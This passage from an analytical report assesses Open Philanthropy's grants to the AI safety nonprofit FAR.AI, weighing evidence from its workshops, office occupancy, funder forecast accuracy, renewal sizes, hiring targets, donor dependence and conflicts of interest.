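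One event, a small workshop in April 2024, has a traceable result. FAR.AI says in *Past Events* that it led to a joint position paper on "Guaranteed Safe AI", an approach that seeks quantitative guarantees of safety. It also says the participants had "independently converged" on these ideas beforehand, so the workshop may have prompted them to write a paper together but probably did not prompt their work on the subject.

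The attendance figures have the same weakness. Five of the seven workshops took place alongside a major conference that many participants would have attended anyway, and they could have met there informally. FAR.AI also chooses whom to admit, and people who apply to an alignment workshop are already interested in alignment. It admitted only about 15% of the fellows in the newcomer's programme who applied to the London workshop. Given this selection, one would expect attendees to be doing good safety research even if the workshop had no effect on them.

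Occupancy is equally weak evidence of the office's benefit, because some members would have rented desks elsewhere or worked from home without FAR.Labs. The Bay Area has other spaces for people in the field, such as Constellation in Berkeley and Mox in San Francisco, which offers free visits twice a month to staff of several AI safety organisations, including FAR.AI. The benefit of FAR.Labs is how much better it is than the next-best place to work. That difference could be small for an established organisation and larger for a researcher who would otherwise work alone.

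Even so, a small benefit could be enough to justify the spending. Suppose that a researcher costs $140,000 a year in salary and overheads. A $14,000 subsidy is then worthwhile if the office makes that researcher 10% more productive, and good company, useful criticism and not having to organise lunch could plausibly do that. The New Orleans grant was only slightly more than that researcher's annual cost, so it would have been worth making if the workshop led just one of its 149 participants to do an extra year or so of good safety research.

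That calculation leaves out the participants' time. Two days for 149 people is 298 working days, more than one person works in a year. Counting that time roughly doubles the benefit the workshop needed to produce, though that benefit is still modest.

A bigger problem is that the argument would justify almost any meeting of capable researchers. Open Philanthropy needed to know whether FAR.AI's workshops did more good than another group's workshops, or than paying for another researcher, and a low break-even point doesn't show that.

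FAR.AI may be able to find out what the office and workshops achieved. The office manager's duties include tracking how people use the space and how satisfied members are. Applicants to the London workshop had to write down their goals and whom they hoped to meet, so FAR.AI could ask them a year later what came of it. It could also compare the people it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly turned away, to see whether those admitted went on to write more safety papers or find more new co-authors.

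## What renewals, forecasts and targets show about the funder's expectations

Open Philanthropy's staff often write down what they expect of a grant before they make it. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) explained that they recommend each grant in an internal write-up, which covers the case for the grant, their doubts about it and, optionally, forecasts, each with a probability and a date. Prieto's examples include an 80% chance that the staff will want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

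Forecasts like these would be the best evidence of what Open Philanthropy expected from FAR.AI. Each write-up typically had three to eight, so the seventeen grants since FAR.AI's founding could have produced about 50 to 140. Because the public grant entries include neither forecasts nor evaluations, outsiders have to infer the funder's expectations from its later decisions and from FAR.AI's own targets.

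### How accurate the forecasts were

Staff usually score a forecast when the grant comes up for renewal, because they are already collecting information about how the grant went. The person who made the forecast normally also scores it.

By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due, and they had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

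The staff's average was 0.217, only somewhat better than answering 50% every time. Their calibration was good, in that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. The main exception was events they thought more than 90% likely. Just over half of those happened, but the staff had scored only eight such forecasts.

The staff were weak at resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. About half the events happened, so a perfect forecaster would have had a resolution of 0.25. The staff's was 0.037. The Brier score here equals 0.25 minus resolution plus calibration error, so the calibration error was only about 0.004, and further practice at calibration would hardly have helped. Prieto noted that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

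Even the score of 0.217 may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Staff could have chosen events that were easy to predict, or scored ambiguous results generously. They had also left 487 overdue forecasts unscored, which may differ from the scored ones.

These figures are too old to describe the FAR.AI grants, since only the 2021 grant for Ethan Perez's research came before March 2022. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, confirmed that staff were still making and tracking predictions about their grants' core outcomes. They may have become better at it. If they haven't, their forecasts about FAR.AI would be a better guide to their hopes than to FAR.AI's likely achievements.

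### What the renewals imply

Renewals prompt Open Philanthropy staff to score their old forecasts, so someone there probably looked at FAR.AI's earlier results before approving more money in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The renewals are therefore some evidence that the results were acceptable. They would be stronger evidence if Open Philanthropy published how often it rejects renewal requests.

The size of the renewals is more informative. The three April 2024 awards, for general support, the office and events, come to about $2.2 million a year. The two 2025 awards come to about $12.9 million a year, about six times as much, if the April 2025 events grant has a two-year term like the one before it. Over the same period, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

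However, the sixfold figure depends on which grants are included. It leaves out the $12 million for regranting and the undated $2.4 million for communications and outreach, which probably belongs to 2024. Grantable, a company that compiles grants from tax filings, lists a single payment to FAR.AI of $14,420,253, exactly the sum of these two grants, so the funder probably approved them at around the same time.

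| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's own work, per year of funding | $2.2 million | $12.9 million | 5.9 times |
| The same, with the communications grant in 2024 | $3.4 million | $12.9 million | 3.8 times |
| All commitments to FAR.AI, without the communications grant | $19.0 million | $35.3 million | 1.9 times |
| The funder's AI safety commitments | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |

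FAR.AI received about 11% of the funder's total AI safety commitments in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so its overall share did not grow. However, most of the 2024 money was for outside researchers, while the 2025 money was for FAR.AI's own work.

A larger budget therefore explains part of the increase, but not why so much more of the money went to FAR.AI. Earlier estimates of when AI will transform the world explain some of the rest. Coefficient Giving gives these shorter timelines as a reason for its own expansion, which had put it on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It also expects new donors to enter the field, wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well, and has urged grantees to propose bigger budgets, including for computing and salaries. A funder with these beliefs might give FAR.AI much more money without thinking any better of its work.

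FAR.AI also took on more work. The September 2025 award pays for an internship and fellowship programme as well as research and the governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The 2024 grants came with no such list of new activities. Without a breakdown of the award, it is unclear how much of the increase pays for work FAR.AI was already doing.

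Still, these explanations are most plausible if the staff were at least fairly satisfied. Coefficient Giving says that it doesn't think every organisation should grow, and that it funds teams generously when it believes in them. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, and the 2025 awards gave it about one and a half times that amount each year. A funder probably wouldn't give that much to a group whose results had disappointed it. The description of the September 2025 award also places it in the programme on risks from advanced AI, which suggests that the staff who specialise in AI supported it, as well as those who build up the field.

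The award was unusually large for its time, because most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks came later, in 2026. It looks less unusual beside those later grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, received more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three. Both get far more per year than FAR.AI. The comparison is only suggestive, because these organisations do different work and the funder may have raised its grants to everyone between 2025 and 2026.

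The 2024 grants for general support and the office run out in 2027. Coefficient Giving's decision on whether to renew the general support will be a better test than the 2025 awards were, because by then FAR.AI will have had time to spend much of the new money.

### Whether FAR.AI met its own targets

FAR.AI's public targets are the nearest substitute for the funder's forecasts. The targets it announced in January 2026 closely match the purposes of the September 2025 award, so FAR.AI probably told the funder something similar.

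| Target | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five more technical staff | December 2024 | Unclear, but plausible |
| Over 30 researchers, up from 15 | January 2027 | About 25 |
| A technical governance team | No date | Not listed as a separate team |
| 20 or more fellows a year | No date | Unclear |
| Three Alignment Workshops a year | 2026 | Two held, third planned for winter |
| 3 to 5 major technical breakthroughs | 2028 | Not yet due, and too vague to score |

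In December 2023 FAR.AI had five technical staff. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, it wanted to add up to five more within a year but had secured enough funding for only one or two. It had 15 by January 2026. If it grew steadily, it would have had about ten by the end of 2024, the most it had hoped for. Because the target was "up to five" hires, even one would arguably have met it.

In January 2026, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 to over 30 researchers within a year. A job advertisement, *Head of Engineering (Research)*, describes the same expansion as growth from three research groups to five. *Team*, FAR.AI's staff page, listed 25 people under technical staff in late November 2026. Five of them had other roles, such as programme manager or infrastructure engineer, so the number of researchers may be closer to 20. Even if all 25 counted as researchers, FAR.AI would need at least six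 more by mid-January 2027, so it will probably miss the target.

This would be a fairly mild failure. FAR.AI took about two years to add its previous ten technical staff, then added roughly ten more in under eleven months. Hiring good researchers is slow, and filling the posts on time with weaker candidates might have been worse. The faster hiring is also one of the few visible effects of the 2025 funding.

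The fellowship is harder to assess. In early 2026 FAR.AI announced a paid, full-time programme lasting three to six months, open to people anywhere in the world, with a route to permanent jobs. *Team* lists no fellows, but a staff page could easily omit people on short placements. It also lists no governance team, although a separate one was among the stated purposes of the September 2025 award. Some technical staff may do governance work, and FAR.AI has become more involved with governments.

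FAR.AI held workshops in London and Seoul in 2026 and planned one in the Bay Area for the winter. In its announcement, FAR.AI also promised events in new regions, "including Asia and the Global South". It had already held a workshop in Asia, in Singapore in 2025, and none of the three 2026 workshops is in the Global South.

The most important target is the least useful because FAR.AI did not define a "major technical breakthrough". *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* suggests that its research directions could be as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Three to five breakthroughs of that size from about 30 researchers would be extremely surprising, but FAR.AI could reach the target in a year if a well-received conference paper is enough. Its aims of influencing safety standards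 at leading AI companies and informing "key decision makers" are similarly vague. A prediction that at least two of those companies would adopt a named FAR.AI method by 2028 would be much easier to score.

### How much FAR.AI depends on Open Philanthropy

FAR.AI's tax filing for 2024, as reproduced by Siviq, a website that collects nonprofit filings, shows revenue of $24.3 million and spending of $8.6 million, both roughly triple the 2023 figures.

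| Activity | Spending in 2024 | Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2.96 million | $0.72 million (general support) |
| Events and workshops | $1.96 million | $0.90 million |
| Office | $1.14 million | $0.57 million |
| Regranting | $1.46 million | $12 million in total |
| Management | $1.09 million | – |

Even if FAR.AI had spent all its general support on research, that would have paid for at most about a quarter of its research at 2024 levels. The earmarked grants covered about half the cost of the office and of the events. FAR.AI also earned $429,000 from its programmes, much of it probably from office memberships.

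The regranting started slowly. All $1.46 million regranted by the end of 2024 went to one organisation in Europe, most likely ETH Zurich, where Florian Tramèr works. If that money came from the $12 million grant, about 12% of the grant had reached researchers by then.

Tax filings are a poor guide to who decided to fund FAR.AI. Grantable lists $31.5 million in grants between 2022 and 2025, of which only $1.4 million came directly from Good Ventures. The largest payers are the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for donors and pay it out on their advice. The Silicon Valley foundation's $625,000 payment in 2022 exactly matches Open Philanthropy's first general-support grant. But the foundation also paid $4.2 million in 2023, about four times what Open Philanthropy awarded that year, so it must have been passing on other donors' money as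 well.

Comparing Open Philanthropy's published awards with FAR.AI's total receipts gives a better estimate of its share of FAR.AI's funding. According to Siviq, FAR.AI received $33.4 million in gifts and grants from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy awarded $21.2 million in those years, or $23.6 million with the communications grant, which is between 63% and 71% of the total. Without the grants for other people's work, the share is between 37% and 50%. These figures are rough because FAR.AI may not have recorded each award in the year Open Philanthropy made it.

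Until the end of 2024, other donors paid for half or more of FAR.AI's own work. The 2025 awards probably changed that. FAR.AI had $7.7 million in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024, enough for about eleven months at that year's rate of spending. It had 22 employees in 2024 and listed about 51 staff in November 2026, so the same reserve would now run out much sooner if Coefficient Giving stopped its support.

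### What other funders and reviewers thought

FAR.AI's other supporters in 2025 included Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their support could show that they independently reached the same view of FAR.AI as Open Philanthropy, but FAR.AI's announcement doesn't give their reasons. The tax filings give only broad purposes, such as "general support" and "fund charitable activities".

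Gleave's fellowship from Schmidt Sciences is more informative because it funds a specific project. One team will train models to have hidden objectives, and another will develop tools to find and remove them. The 28 fellows in that year's group share more than $18 million, or about $640,000 each on average, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. FAR.AI didn't disclose Gleave's share.

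The European Commission's judgement is probably the most independent, because a public body buying a service has less reason than an AI safety donor to be generous to an AI safety nonprofit. The Commission awarded FAR.AI, with partners SaferAI and SecureBio, a contract to assess whether advanced AI models increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contract is good evidence that FAR.AI can test models competently, although the partners' expertise may have strongly influenced the award. It is weak evidence about the quality of FAR.AI's longer-term research.

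Outside researchers have criticised particular results, such as the first attack on KataGo, but whether FAR.AI is a good use of a donor's money is a separate question. The strongest reason to doubt the larger grants may be FAR.AI's breadth. The organisation now describes itself in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, which lists basic research, grantmaking, events, consulting for AI developers, advising governments and publicly ranking the safety of models. These activities may help each other, as FAR.AI argues, but they also need the attention of the same few leaders, and a funder that likes one of them may end up paying for the others.

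The consulting also creates a conflict of interest, because FAR.AI may rank the models of companies that pay it. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says that it keeps the right to publish insights that aren't confidential, refuses agreements that would stop it commenting on publicly available models, and limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue. That limit is looser than it sounds, because it would have allowed $2.4 million in 2024, more than three times Open Philanthropy's annual general support. FAR.AI's revenue that year probably included the $12 million it was holding for other researchers, which would have raised the limit.
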